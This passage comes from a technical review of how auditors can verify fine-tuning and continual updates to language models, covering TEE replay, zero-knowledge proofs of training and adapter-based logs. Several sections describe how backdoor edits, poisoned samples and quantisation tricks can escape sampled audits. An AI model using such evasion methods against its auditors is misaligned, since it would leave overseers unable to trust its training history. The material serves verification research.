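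| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 8 | 21% | 146.2 GB | 48.2 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 × 16 | 18% | 131.3 GB | 76.2 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 × 4 | 28% | 303.8 GB | 29.8 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 8 | 17% | 206.4 GB | 77.5 s |
| Qwen3-14B | 4 × 16 | 11% | 178.9 GB | 122.1 s |

The slowdown looks tolerable, and larger blocks reduce it. Storage is the bigger problem. Even the lowest storage figure for Llama is 131.3 GB for 2,048 samples, or about 64 MB per sample. At that rate, a million samples would need 64 TB. A single step produces about 1 GB of evidence, compared with 611 bytes for a record in *AuditableLLM*.

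Storage has two parts. Jin and colleagues write the total as

(⌈*T*/*B_S*⌉ / *I_C*) × (|θ| + |*s*|) + (⌈*L*/*B_L*⌉ + 1) × *T* × (|*x*| + |∇*x*|)

The first part is for full checkpoints, each with weights θ and optimiser state *s*. With *T* steps in blocks of *B_S*, the provider saves a checkpoint every *I_C* blocks. The second part is for the activations *x* and their gradients at the edges of the layer groups, with *L* layers in groups of *B_L*. Both parts grow in proportion to the number of steps.

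Under AFTUNE, full-parameter training takes only about a quarter more storage than LoRA. With the same block size, storage for Llama was 146.2 GB for full-parameter training and 114.8 GB for LoRA, even though LoRA changes only small adapters and the frozen base model is stored once. The slowdown was 21% for full-parameter training and 16% for LoRA. LoRA saves so little because the activations and gradients, which take up most of the storage, are the same size whichever weights the provider trains.

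These figures are for SGD, a simpler optimiser that doesn't keep the running averages AdamW needs. With AdamW and the 4 × 8 blocks, the slowdown for Llama rose to 33% and storage to 206.6 GB, about 101 megabytes per sample. Qwen with AdamW didn't fit on the group's graphics processors.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the 4 × 8 setting gives roughly 128 blocks. One TEE would take about 1.7 hours to check them all, whereas the training took 76 seconds. The customer can spread the blocks over many TEEs, which don't use the graphics processors. But when a block starts between two saved checkpoints, the provider must first rebuild its starting state, and the result must match the original digest exactly. Rebuilding took up to 15 seconds.

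### The chance of catching a change

Most customers would therefore check a sample. Suppose the provider has altered *k* blocks and the auditor checks a random fraction π of all blocks. Each altered block escapes with probability 1 − π. If these events were independent, all *k* would escape with probability (1 − π)*ᵏ*, so the auditor would find at least one with probability

P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)*ᵏ*

This slightly understates the true figure, because an auditor who never picks the same block twice does a little better.

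A 1% sample of 1,000 blocks is ten blocks. If the provider altered 100 of the 1,000, the auditor has about a 65% chance of finding at least one altered block (the approximation gives 63%). If the provider altered only one, the chance is 1%. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to check 29 blocks if 100 were altered, and 950 if one was.

Sampling is good at catching a provider that cheats often. A provider that skips half the training steps to save money alters half the blocks. Jin and colleagues calculate that checking 5% of the blocks would expose it 99.3% of the time. Tampering with the weights is much harder to catch, because a provider can do it in a single step. If it changed 10% of Llama's parameters in one step, an auditor who checked half of all the 4 × 8 blocks would have a 50% chance of noticing.

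Backdoors can be small enough for random sampling to miss. The group tested two published weight-editing methods for inserting backdoors, applying each to four neighbouring layers. The edits fell within two blocks, and replaying those blocks revealed large deviations, but a random 1% sample of blocks would include at least one of them only about 2% of the time.

An edit that is missed at first is also hard to find later. The provider can train honestly from the altered weights, so every later block replays correctly. In continual learning, the same would be true of later rounds, because they would inherit the altered weights.

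Berghoff had derived much the same formula and pointed out that spot checks can miss a small number of alterations. If the provider alters five of 2,500 stretches of training between checkpoints and 50 are checked, it escapes detection about 90% of the time. However, very small changes may not be enough to plant a useful backdoor, so the provider can't always alter so little.

An auditor can improve the odds of catching poisoned examples by checking blocks in the lowest layers, where those examples must enter. Jin and colleagues consider a provider that replaces 10% of the training samples and packs the replacements into as few steps as possible. Checking 20% of all blocks at random catches this 35.9% of the time, while checking a 10% sample drawn only from input blocks catches it 97.8% of the time. That 10% seems to be a share of all blocks, which would cover about 13 of the 16 input blocks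 in the 4 × 8 setting.

The auditor should also wait to begin checks until the provider has handed over every digest. If checks begin during training, the provider can see when the TEE is in use and may work out which blocks the auditor prefers. If a model never stops learning, the auditor can follow this advice only if the model's training history is divided into finished rounds.

### Access, retained data and honest hardware

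AFTUNE does not require the provider to reveal its weights, but it does require a customer who supplies the data and can hash them independently. A provider that keeps training its own model on text it has collected has no such customer. It could commit to the data before each round, as Shavit suggests, and the auditor could then check that training used those data.

All these methods also require the provider to keep everything needed for a replay until the audit is over. Shavit notes that each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes. Deletion requests make this harder, because a provider that erases someone's records can no longer repeat the steps that used them. The auditor would have to check those steps before the deletion or accept that nobody can replay them. If the provider simply fails to produce a file, the auditor shouldn't excuse it, and in Shavit's scheme refusing to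 cooperate would be a sign of guilt.

The hardware must also be trustworthy. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the auditor needs machines that can reproduce parts of the training, which may be impossible if the provider uses rare or proprietary chips. AFTUNE avoids this problem by relying on the TEE, but Jin and colleagues leave attacks on the TEE out of scope. The TEE is in the provider's data centre, and Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat the features that verify its software. Shavit proposes having inspectors check a random sample of chips for tampering, which an ordinary fine-tuning customer could hardly arrange.

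## The case for cryptographic proofs of training

Replay is awkward for both sides because a provider with valuable weights won't want to hand them to an auditor, and a suspicious auditor won't want to rely on a protected chip in the provider's building. Supporters of cryptographic proofs want a log that requires neither access to the weights nor trust in the hardware. For each update, usually one optimiser step, the provider would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the new weights follow from the old ones by the stated procedure. The proof would reveal neither the weights nor the data.

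Full proofs would also catch edits that spot checks miss. An auditor who replays a sample of steps can easily miss a single altered one. If every step needs a proof, the provider has practically no chance of producing a valid one for the altered step. Anyone can check these proofs in milliseconds to seconds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) surveys such systems and finds that the burden falls on the provider, because making a proof takes far longer than the computation it covers.

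### What the provider must prove for one update

VeriLoRA, which Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first presented as *zkLoRA*, shows what a proof of one update involves. The provider commits to the frozen base model and the starting adapters. For each batch it then proves that the forward pass gives the claimed loss, that the backward pass gives the claimed gradients, and that the optimiser step gives the new adapters. The optimiser step is plain gradient descent,

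*A* ← *A* − η ∂*L*/∂*A*

*B* ← *B* − η ∂*L*/∂*B*

where *A* and *B* are the adapter matrices, *L* is the loss and η is the learning rate. Proving this step took a fraction of a second in the group's tests. The forward and backward passes accounted for nearly all the proving time.

Those passes consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum. To prove a large sum, the provider uses the sumcheck protocol, in which the auditor asks a few random questions instead of redoing the addition. Suppose the provider claims that 3, 5, 2 and 7 add up to 17, and arranges them in a table with 3 and 5 in row 0 and 2 and 7 in row 1. The row totals, 8 and 9, lie on the line 8 + *x*. The provider sends this line, and the auditor checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 17.

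The auditor then picks a random *x*, say 4, where the line gives 12. Extending both columns in a straight line to row 4 gives −1 and 13, which do add up to 12. The provider next sends the line through these two numbers, −1 + 14*y*. The auditor picks a random *y*, say 3, where this second line gives 41. The provider opens its commitment at row 4, column 3, and the auditor checks that the value there is 41. This step requires a special kind of commitment that the provider can open at any point without showing the rest of the data.

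A provider that claimed 18 would have to send a false line in the first round, and a false line meets the true one in at most one point. VeriLoRA draws its random points from about 2²⁵⁴ values, so the chance of drawing that point is negligible. Each round halves the table, so a sum of a million terms takes 20 rounds. In practice, the provider derives the random points from a hash of its earlier messages, so the auditor doesn't have to be present.

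Some operations in a language model don't reduce to sums and products. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities using exponentials. The provider handles these operations by showing that every input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs. VeriLoRA's tables have 65,536 entries, far too few to cover the range of softmax inputs, so the provider splits each input into five digits and looks up each digit separately.

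A proof covers only the rules that its designers wrote into it. *ReplayAudit* (Xia et al.) makes this point about per-step proofs. If a provider trains with AdamW, for example, the rules must include the optimiser's running averages.

### Why the arithmetic changes

Sumcheck requires that the order of addition not affect the result, but on the processors that train language models it does, because they round intermediate results. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 equals 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. Proof systems avoid rounding during the computation by working in a finite field, usually the whole numbers below a large prime, where counting returns to zero after the last number. The provider must first convert the model's numbers to whole numbers, for example by multiplying a weight of 0.3712 by 1,000 and rounding the result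 to 371.

This conversion accounts for a large part of the computing resources a proof requires. The numbers in a proof can be 256 bits long, while training chips get their speed from circuits that multiply 16-bit numbers. The provider must also account for every intermediate value in the training step. For a model with 7 billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of adapter training takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on an 80-gigabyte processor only because the software handles one layer at a time.

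Converting a model also affects which computation the proof describes. If the provider trains in whole-number arithmetic and releases the result, the proof applies to the released model. If it trains in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, and then proves a converted copy of the run, the two runs produce slightly different weights, and the proof applies to a model that nobody uses. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang accept this difference for proofs about a model's answers but not for proofs of training, which are meant to establish what the processors did.

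### Proofs of adapter training

*VeriLoRA*, the version published in 2026, reports tests on six models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each test covered one training step on a single text sample, run on one A100 processor. Proving the step took 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for OPT-13B, and checking the proof took 1.9 to 3.7 seconds. The provider also needed 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the weights. Since the base model stays frozen, the provider should be able to reuse most of that work in later steps.

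An ordinary training step took 0.89 seconds for the paper's 3-billion-weight model. Proving it took 137 times as long, or about 312 times if one includes the commitments. These figures suggest a smaller gap than the roughly three orders of magnitude the paper describes, but the burden is still heavy. Jin and colleagues used 2,048 samples in their AFTUNE experiments, where training an 8-billion-weight model took 76 seconds. If VeriLoRA's proving time grows in proportion to the number of samples, proving training on that many would take one processor between three and six days.

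VeriLoRA's protocol concentrates on the computation, while *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also aims to show the auditor which data the provider was allowed to use. Before training, the provider commits to a manifest of the data's sources, preprocessing and licences, along with counters that enforce quotas in each epoch. A quota might cap the share of text from one source. The provider must then prove that each batch came from the committed dataset, using either a selection rule that anyone can repeat or one that hides which examples it picked.

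This system's rules cover AdamW, and the group reports no quota violations in its tests. Proving a 2,048-token step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds, depending on the adapter's size. That looks much faster than VeriLoRA, but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so the times are hard to compare. The simplified arithmetic raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2–3%.

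As with any commitment, the manifest may be false. A provider that attached the wrong licence to a document could still prove that it had followed the manifest.

### Joining proofs into a history

If a provider published a separate proof for every training step, auditors would have more and more proofs to check. Kaizen, a system for proving the training of neural networks, avoids this with recursion. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that each new proof shows that the latest update was correct and that the previous proof was valid. The newest proof therefore covers the whole history, and it doesn't get longer as training continues. Akgül and colleagues similarly fold their step proofs into one for each epoch and then into one for the whole run. The final proof is about 4–6 megabytes, and an auditor can check it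 in under 200 milliseconds.

Recursive proofs suit continual learning because an auditor who arrives after 50 rounds needs to check only the newest proof, and the provider can extend that proof after each new round. Proofs also work better than replay for deletion requests, because an auditor can still check a proof after the provider has erased the data behind it.

Joining proofs saves work only for the auditor. The provider still has to prove every step, so proving time grows with the length of the training.

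### What full-parameter training would add

VeriLoRA and the system by Akgül and colleagues both keep the base model frozen. VeriLoRA adds adapters to only one matrix in each layer, the attention mechanism's value projection. In full-parameter training, the provider would have to prove gradients for all the matrices in each layer, and for the normalisation settings and the output layer. AdamW would add two running averages for every weight, or 26 billion extra numbers for a 13-billion-weight model.

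The provider would also lose the benefit of a fixed base model. When Xia and colleagues measured adapter training, the work of opening commitments to the frozen weights barely changed as the text grew from 64 to 2,048 tokens. In full-parameter training, those weights change at every step, so the provider would need a new commitment each time. At VeriLoRA's speed for OPT-13B, committing to the weights for 1,000 steps would take more than six days, not including the time to prove the training.

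Researchers have proved full training only for much smaller models. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) traces this work from logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to deep networks. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, *zkDL* (2023) handles image classifiers with tens of millions of weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen needs about 15 minutes to prove each training iteration of VGG-11, another image classifier. Even the largest of these models is more than a hundred times smaller than the 13-billion-weight models whose adapters VeriLoRA trained. Liang and colleagues consider proving every backward pass of a large language model impractical with current techniques.

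### Committing to every step and proving a few

A provider can avoid most of the cost by committing to all its training steps and proving only those that an auditor picks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two older systems for outsourced training, VeriML and zkMLaaS, that prove randomly chosen parts of a run in this way. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have designed a version for full-parameter pre-training at the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Their procedure has five steps:

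1. Before training, the provider publishes a digest that covers the dataset, the starting weights and a private description of the training step.
2. During training, its processors compute Merkle roots for six sets of intermediate results per layer at every step and add them to a hash chain. A separate device records the traffic between machines, as an outside witness.
3. The provider keeps the weights from the latest 100 steps. One copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, so the store needs 81 terabytes.
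4. The auditor signs the end of a stretch of the chain, so that the provider can't change it, and then picks steps and individual numbers at random.
5. The provider reloads the weights for a chosen step, runs it again on ordinary hardware, and proves that the results match the published roots.

The provider can keep its model's design secret. Earlier proofs of training generally don't allow this, because the auditor must know the training algorithm. The proof also covers the actual BF16 arithmetic. For each multiplication and addition, it splits the numbers into sign, exponent and digits, and checks that the processor rounded correctly. This takes about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up a proof.

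The shortcuts that make large sums easier to prove don't work when the arithmetic involves rounding. Checking one full training step directly would take about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, which would occupy 1,024 processors for roughly 174 years at the assumed speed. The design therefore checks only 4,605 random entries in most of the matrix products, which reduces the time to about seven hours.

If a fraction *f* of the entries in a product is wrong, the probability of missing all of them is

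(1 − *f*)⁴⁶⁰⁵

The probability that the check misses every wrong entry is about 10⁻²⁰ when 1% of the entries are wrong, but rises to 1% when 0.1% are wrong. A 2,048 by 16,384 matrix product has about 33.6 million entries, so the check would find a single false entry only about once in 7,300 attempts. The group acknowledges that it has no firm guarantee for deviations below 1%.

Sampling also limits how many steps the auditor can cover. For a run of 100,000 steps that costs $100 million, the group suggests this mix:

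| What the provider proves | Time on 1,024 processors | Cost of each proof | Number of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 min | $60 | 500 |
| Six layers in a row | 11 min | $360 | 100 |
| A whole step | 7 h | $14,000 | 10 |

The proofs would cost about $326,000 in total, or 0.33% of the budget. But if the provider tampered with only one step, the ten whole-step proofs would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of covering it. The smaller proofs would add little to that chance, since each covers only a small part of one step. Like replay, this design is weak against small edits, but it keeps the weights private.

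Random checks work much better against large violations. If a provider trains on twice as much data as it declared, half of its steps use examples from outside the committed dataset, and seven random checks would reveal this 99% of the time. The design can also enforce a limit on total computation. Each step proof includes a running total of the operations so far, and the provider can't produce a valid proof once that total exceeds the committed limit. The group thinks that checking only this limit would cost between $15,000 and $25,000.

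The group estimates that training a 405-billion-weight model would slow by 2–10%. This is based partly on tests with a 7-billion-weight model on eight processors. Those tests measured the slowdown from making training repeatable, which is the largest part of the total. The figures for hashing and proving speed are also estimates.

The 81-terabyte store covers only 100 steps, which is less than two minutes of training at the speed of about a second per step that the group assumes when it calculates the overhead of hashing. Keeping the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. To prove an older step without its stored weights, the provider would have to rebuild them from a saved checkpoint by repeating the training exactly.

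The snapshots also leave out the optimiser state. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat the next weights as a function of the current weights and the gradients, but an AdamW update also depends on its running averages. Storing two FP32 averages for each weight would add about 3.2 terabytes to every snapshot, four times the size of the weights.

The paper presents a plan with 13 open problems, although its title says that verification is possible. The group expects a working demonstration to take about three years. They report that nobody has yet proved backpropagation in ordinary floating-point arithmetic for a model with even a million weights. They consider this step the riskiest part of the plan and say that failure would mean redesigning the protocol.

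The plan doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which send each token through only a few of their many parts. This leaves out some of the largest open models. The plan also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which a provider may well use in later rounds of continual learning.

### Proving the finished model

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving a property of the trained model instead. In zkLLMPoT, the auditor first chooses a test, such as the average loss on a text, and the range of scores they will accept. The provider then commits to the weights, and the auditor reveals the test texts. Finally, the provider proves the committed model's score on those texts. The auditor withholds the texts until the provider has committed because a provider that knew them in advance could train the model to do well on them.

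The proof covers a forward pass but not the backward pass or the optimiser, so it takes the same amount of computation whether the model was trained for a thousand steps or a million. With texts of 512 tokens, proving took between 41 and 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking took less than half a second. The proving times cover only the main operations, which were benchmarked separately, so a complete proof could take longer.

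At that price, a provider that keeps training its model could prove a test score for every version it releases. The test can measure skill at a task, the difference in loss between two groups of people, or how often the model refuses harmful requests.

zkLLMPoT doesn't show that any particular training took place, although its name stands for a zero-knowledge proof of training. A provider could copy a rival's model and pass the test with it. The proof also gives no evidence of how many updates the model went through, their order, or how much computing power they used. The auditor would miss a backdoor unless the test texts happened to include its trigger.

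The auditor can't reliably recover the missing information by testing the model. Suppose a customer wants to know whether the provider trained on their records. Liang and colleagues suggest proving the model's loss on a given text, since an unusually low loss may mean the model has memorised it. But a normal loss doesn't show that the provider left the text out. Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that such tests can't reliably confirm or rule out that a model trained on a particular record. To answer the customer, the provider would have to prove what went into each update.

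Like replay, a proof of the training path doesn't show that the training data were harmless. In the mortgage example, a test of the finished model could show that the chatbot gave poor advice, while proofs of the updates could help to trace when the fault arose. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, which combines both approaches. The provider first commits to its data and weights and proves that the weights resulted from training. Auditors can later ask the provider to compute other properties and prove the answers. This gives auditors the most information, but the provider must first produce a full proof of training.

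A log that contained only proofs about finished models would not establish that each version came from the previous one. If a provider released 50 versions and proved a test score for each, an auditor could trust the scores but would have no evidence that version 31 came from version 30 rather than from an unrelated model.

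## The case for confining updates to a small separate file

Hash chains, replay and cryptographic proofs are all harder to use when an update may change every weight. A provider can avoid much of this difficulty by freezing the model it first released and storing whatever the model learns afterwards in small separate files, one for each update. An update here means a whole training session, not a single optimiser step.

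An adapter is small enough for the log to store the updates themselves, whereas *AuditableLLM* stores only digests of them. An auditor can then open the adapter file, hash it and load it into the model.

### Adapters as log entries

To keep such a log with LoRA, the provider publishes one digest of the base model. For each update it stores the adapter, the scaling constant α, and the digests of the adapter and the base. Suppose an auditor wants the version of the bank's chatbot that advised a customer in March. They can rebuild it without repeating any training by loading the base, checking its digest, and adding the adapter's correction to each matrix that has one.

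To withdraw an update, the provider stops loading its file. Because the base model never changed, this restores exactly the model that existed before the update, whereas approximate unlearning left traces in the Sydney group's experiment. A company that trains a separate adapter for each customer can therefore remove one customer's data completely. But if a person's record is one of thousands used to train an adapter, the company has to train that adapter again without it. Neither method removes records that were used to train the base model.

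The log also needs to record which adapter handled each request. One server can keep many adapters in memory and use them at the same time, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. The bank couldn't tell from a list of updates alone which adapter produced the mortgage advice.

An adapter file shows what changed, but an auditor still needs to replay the training or check a proof to confirm that the recorded data and settings produced the change.

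### Merging and stacking

A provider may want to merge an adapter into the base model by adding its values to the base weights. The merged model runs without an extra multiplication and ships as a single file, but that file has a new digest. Subtracting the adapter may not restore the old weights, because computers round the results of arithmetic. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to a weight of 100 gives 100, and subtracting 0.4 then gives 99.6. The provider can therefore reliably return to the base only if it kept a copy.

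Continual learning adds another problem, because the provider may train each new adapter on top of the earlier ones. After three rounds the model is

W₃ = W₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃

where each Δ is one adapter's contribution. Removing Δ₃ restores the model from round two. Removing Δ₁ leaves two adapters that learned to work alongside it, in a combination that nobody has trained or tested. The provider can withdraw the newest update cleanly, but to withdraw an old one it should retrain everything that came after.

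Training every adapter separately on the original base doesn't fully prevent interference between them. *In-Cell Learning* describes an experiment where two parties each trained an update on their own invented facts. The updates changed different matrices, so they shared no weights. With only one update applied, the model recalled 35% of the first party's facts or 39% of the second's. With both applied, these figures fell to 23% and 15%. The experiment used a special kind of update, but the interference came from how the model responded to both changes together, so ordinary adapters would probably have the same problem.

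The results were better when the parties had real facts from different fields and trained each update not to change unrelated answers. Two parties then kept 86.6% of their facts after their updates were combined, but with four parties, the worst-affected party kept 2.6%. An auditor therefore has to test the combination even after testing each file separately.

### Updates inside the rounding interval

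*In-Cell Learning*, a preprint whose third version appeared in September 2026, describes updates designed to survive merging. The method applies to models released in 4-bit form to save memory. A 4-bit file stores each weight as one of 16 codes, and each block of neighbouring weights shares a scale that turns the codes back into numbers. The preprint calls the range of values that round to the same code a cell, and its updates move each weight only within its own cell.

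If the nearest values the file can store are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.42, a weight whose original value was 0.33 is stored as 0.30. The midpoints between 0.30 and its neighbours are 0.25 and 0.36, so any original value between those midpoints would also have been stored as 0.30. The method keeps a safety margin of 1% of this interval's width at each end, which leaves the range from 0.2511 to 0.3589. The stored value is 0.0489 from the lower limit and 0.0589 from the upper one, and the weight's room is the smaller distance, 0.0489.

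Training picks a number between −1 and 1 for each weight and moves the weight by that fraction of its room. If the number is 0.6, the new weight is

0.30 + 0.6 × 0.0489 ≈ 0.3293

The model runs with 0.3293, and anyone can recover 0.30 by rounding this to the nearest storable value. An ordinary adapter might have moved the weight to 0.37, which rounds to 0.42.

For a whole matrix, the rule is

W = Ŵ + M ⊙ tanh(*s*BAᵀ)

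where Ŵ holds the stored values, M holds the room of each weight, *s* is a constant and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A and B are thin matrices like those in LoRA, and they are all that the update file needs to contain. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so in exact arithmetic no training step can push a weight out of its cell.

To check an update, the auditor rounds every weight of the running model and compares the results with the released codes. The auditor must round with the scales in the released file. A quantiser (the software that makes 4-bit files) would normally calculate a new scale from the largest weight in each block, so a small change to that weight could alter the codes of other weights in the block. The digest of the release must also cover the scales, because otherwise a provider could change them and ship a different model with the same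 codes.

After an in-cell update is merged, rounding recovers the release even if the update file is lost, which isn't true of ordinary LoRA. A provider that never merges has less to gain from this method. In tests on a model with 1.7 billion weights, the model recalled 95.5% of new facts with an unmerged LoRA adapter and 93.3% with an in-cell update, a difference too small to mean much. Both reduced the model's ability to predict unrelated text by about the same amount.

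Each update leaves less room for the next. In the example, the second update would start from 0.3293, only 0.0296 below the upper limit, so the room has shrunk by about 40%. To restore it, the provider re-quantises the current weights into a new 4-bit file with new codes and scales. The preprint calls this a major version and the updates in between minor versions. Rounding undoes all the minor versions since the last major one at once. To go back to one of those minor versions instead, the provider needs the update file from that point.

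### Facts written and room used

The group wrote 291 real facts into nine 4-bit models from the Qwen3 and Gemma families, the largest with 32 billion weights. The facts included drug approvals, rocket launches and lottery draws. Afterwards, the models correctly answered 83–99% of 507 questions about them. Six of the models were also tested beforehand, and none answered more than 2% correctly. One of the smallest models recalled all 99 lottery draws, which it could hardly have worked out from general knowledge.

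In a longer experiment, a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights learned six sets of 500 invented facts, one after another. From the second set onwards, half of the training material came from earlier sets. The group re-quantised the model after the second and fourth sets.

| Set of facts | Recall when new | Share of that recall left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.761 | 94.0% |
| 2 | 0.667 | 101.2% |
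| 3 | 0.659 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 0.483 | 119.2% |
| 5 | 0.536 | 102.1% |
| 6 | 0.376 | 100.0% |

The model remembered old facts well but became worse at learning new ones. A second run with a different random seed had the same result, with recall of new facts falling from 0.818 to 0.447. The shrinking space available to each update explains only part of this decline. In a test on the 1.7-billion-weight model, every update could use the whole cell, and recall of new facts still halved over six sets. All six sets came from the same generator, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method works when the subject changes.

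After each of the six updates, the group checked all 6.9 billion weights that the method may change, and every one rounded to the expected code. The last four checks can only have matched the group's own re-quantised files, because the two re-quantisations changed 33.4% and 34.6% of the codes. *In-Cell Learning* therefore can't be right to describe the expected codes as the original vendor's throughout. A log of this sequence would need three base digests and a record of how each later base was made from the one before.

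The check is worth running on every weight because the guarantee can fail in practice. The group's first attempt at the 8-billion-weight sequence failed because 16-bit numbers were too coarse for some very narrow cells. When the group repeated the first update under controlled conditions, 37,443 weights got the wrong code. Freezing the 272,192 weights in the affected blocks fixed this. In two sequences with the smaller model, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update, which an auditor checking a random sample would almost certainly have missed.

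Re-quantising also makes the model slightly worse. The group tested five major versions across three runs, before writing anything new into them. Average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests fell in all five, by a mean of 0.80 points (standard error 0.24). A major version that changed 1.2% of the codes lost about as much accuracy as one that changed 34.6%.

### An unchanged file and a changed model

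According to the preprint, a served model with an in-cell update behaves differently from the released one, so earlier test results don't apply to it. In the six-set experiment, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell by 8.2 points after the first set and by 13.7 points over the whole sequence. Writing facts into the model did far more damage than re-quantising it.

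In the most extreme example, the group trained an ordinary adapter on a model with 4 billion weights at too high a learning rate, then forced every weight back into its cell. The codes matched the release perfectly, so an auditor who checked only the codes would have passed the model. But its perplexity had risen from about 9 to about 3 million, and it recalled none of the new facts.

The codes also don't show what an update teaches, so a file of false facts can pass the check. Attackers have already used the same rounding interval to build models that behave one way at full precision and another way in 4-bit form. The log therefore needs a digest of the base and of every update file, and the provider has to repeat its safety tests on the model that people use. The provider keeps a fixed reference point, which it can restore exactly if the model fails those tests.

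The method is also not yet ready for ordinary use. The group's software runs at about half the speed of the base model because it rebuilds the update for each use. The group ran most of the preprint's experiments only once, including those with the largest models.

### Learning with and without confinement

The group repeated the six-set experiment without the cell limits to measure their effect. The model learned slightly more without them, with recall of new facts totaling 3.63 across the sets, against 3.48 with the limits. It also kept more of its ability to learn, with recall on the sixth set at 62% of recall on the first, against 49% with the limits. But 29% of the weights ended up outside their cells, so rounding could not have recovered the release. These figures come from one run with the limits and one without, both using low-rank updates.

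The low rank may matter more than the cells. A pair of thin matrices can't represent every change that full-parameter training could make, and whether that is a problem depends on what the model has to learn.

Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two public datasets, one for instruction following and one for reasoning. It tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in each setting. LoRA's best rate was about ten times that of full-parameter training, so comparing them at the same rate would have been misleading. On small and medium-sized datasets, LoRA with a high enough rank learned as quickly as full-parameter training and reached about the same loss. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a small replication with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, reports the same result for small datasets.

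LoRA falls behind full-parameter training when there is more to learn than the adapter can hold. Low-rank adapters kept up at first, but the lower the rank, the earlier they fell behind. They still learned after that, but needed more training to make the same progress. This is a serious limit for a provider that wants to keep training its model on large amounts of new text, because such training resembles pre-training. LoRA also did worse than full-parameter training when each step used a large batch, and a higher rank didn't help.

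How well adapters work also depends on which matrices they modify. Each layer of a language model has attention matrices, which bring in information from other words, and MLP matrices, which process each word separately. Adapters on the attention matrices alone did clearly worse than adapters of about the same total size on the MLP matrices. VeriLoRA's proofs cover adapters on a single attention matrix in each layer, so a provider that chose its adapters to suit the proof system would probably get a weaker model.

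In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, LoRA did as well as full-parameter training, even at rank 1. Thinking Machines Lab attributes this to how little information the rewards carry. One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each. If each attempt yields one bit (right or wrong), the rewards provide at most about 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million weights.

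That comparison assumes an adapter can use its weights efficiently. The updates in *In-Cell Learning* stored no more than about 0.003 bits of factual information per trained weight, and at that rate 3 million weights would hold only 9,000 bits. Memorising facts inside narrow cells is a different task, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but the measured results are better evidence than the count of weights. Those results cover only tasks where a program can check the answer.

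There is less evidence about continual learning, and it is mixed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* finds that LoRA forgets less than full-parameter training. But a weight matrix acts more strongly in some directions than in others, and LoRA adds strong new directions, called intruder dimensions, that full-parameter training does not. Weakening them after training restored much of what the model had forgotten and barely affected the new task, which suggests that they cause the forgetting. According to the paper, they are likely to build up when a provider fine-tunes the same model repeatedly, so LoRA's advantage after one round may not last for 50 rounds.

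*In-Cell Learning* includes a more direct comparison, using six sets of facts and a model with 1.7 billion weights. One version used rank-64 updates to the MLP matrices, and the other let training move every MLP weight independently within its cell. At the same learning rate, total recall of new facts across the six sets, out of a possible 6, was between 1.45 and 2.08 with low-rank updates and more than 5 with independent ones. But the independent updates lowered average test scores by 9.8 to 12.3 points, compared with 1.0 to 2.4 for the low-rank updates.

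With a lower learning rate, the independent updates still reached 2.53 and lowered test scores by only 0.7 points, so they taught the model more than the low-rank updates did and harmed it less. But such an update needs a number for every weight it may change, so the provider would no longer have a small file to log.

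## How update size affects the log

When a provider trains every weight, each update can be hundreds of times larger than an adapter file. Each SHA-256 digest in the hash chain takes up 32 bytes regardless of the model's size, but the time needed to compute it grows in proportion to the number of bytes hashed. If the provider saves a full copy of the model at every update, those copies take up by far the most storage.

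### Hashing an adapter and a whole model

Llama-3.2-1B, the model in the Sydney group's experiments, gives a sense of the scale. A rank-*r* adapter on a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns has *r*(*m* + *n*) weights. The group put adapters on seven matrices in each layer: two of 2,048 by 2,048, two of 2,048 by 512, and three of 2,048 by 8,192. At rank 8, one layer needs

8 × (2 × 4,096 + 2 × 2,560 + 3 × 10,240) = 352,256

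adapter weights, and the model's 16 layers need about 5.6 million. The whole model has about 1.24 billion weights, some 220 times as many. In BF16, which uses two bytes per weight, the adapter takes up 11.3 MB and the model 2.47 GB. Over 1,000 updates, the provider would accumulate 32 kilobytes of digests, 11.3 GB of adapters, or 2.47 TB of full copies.

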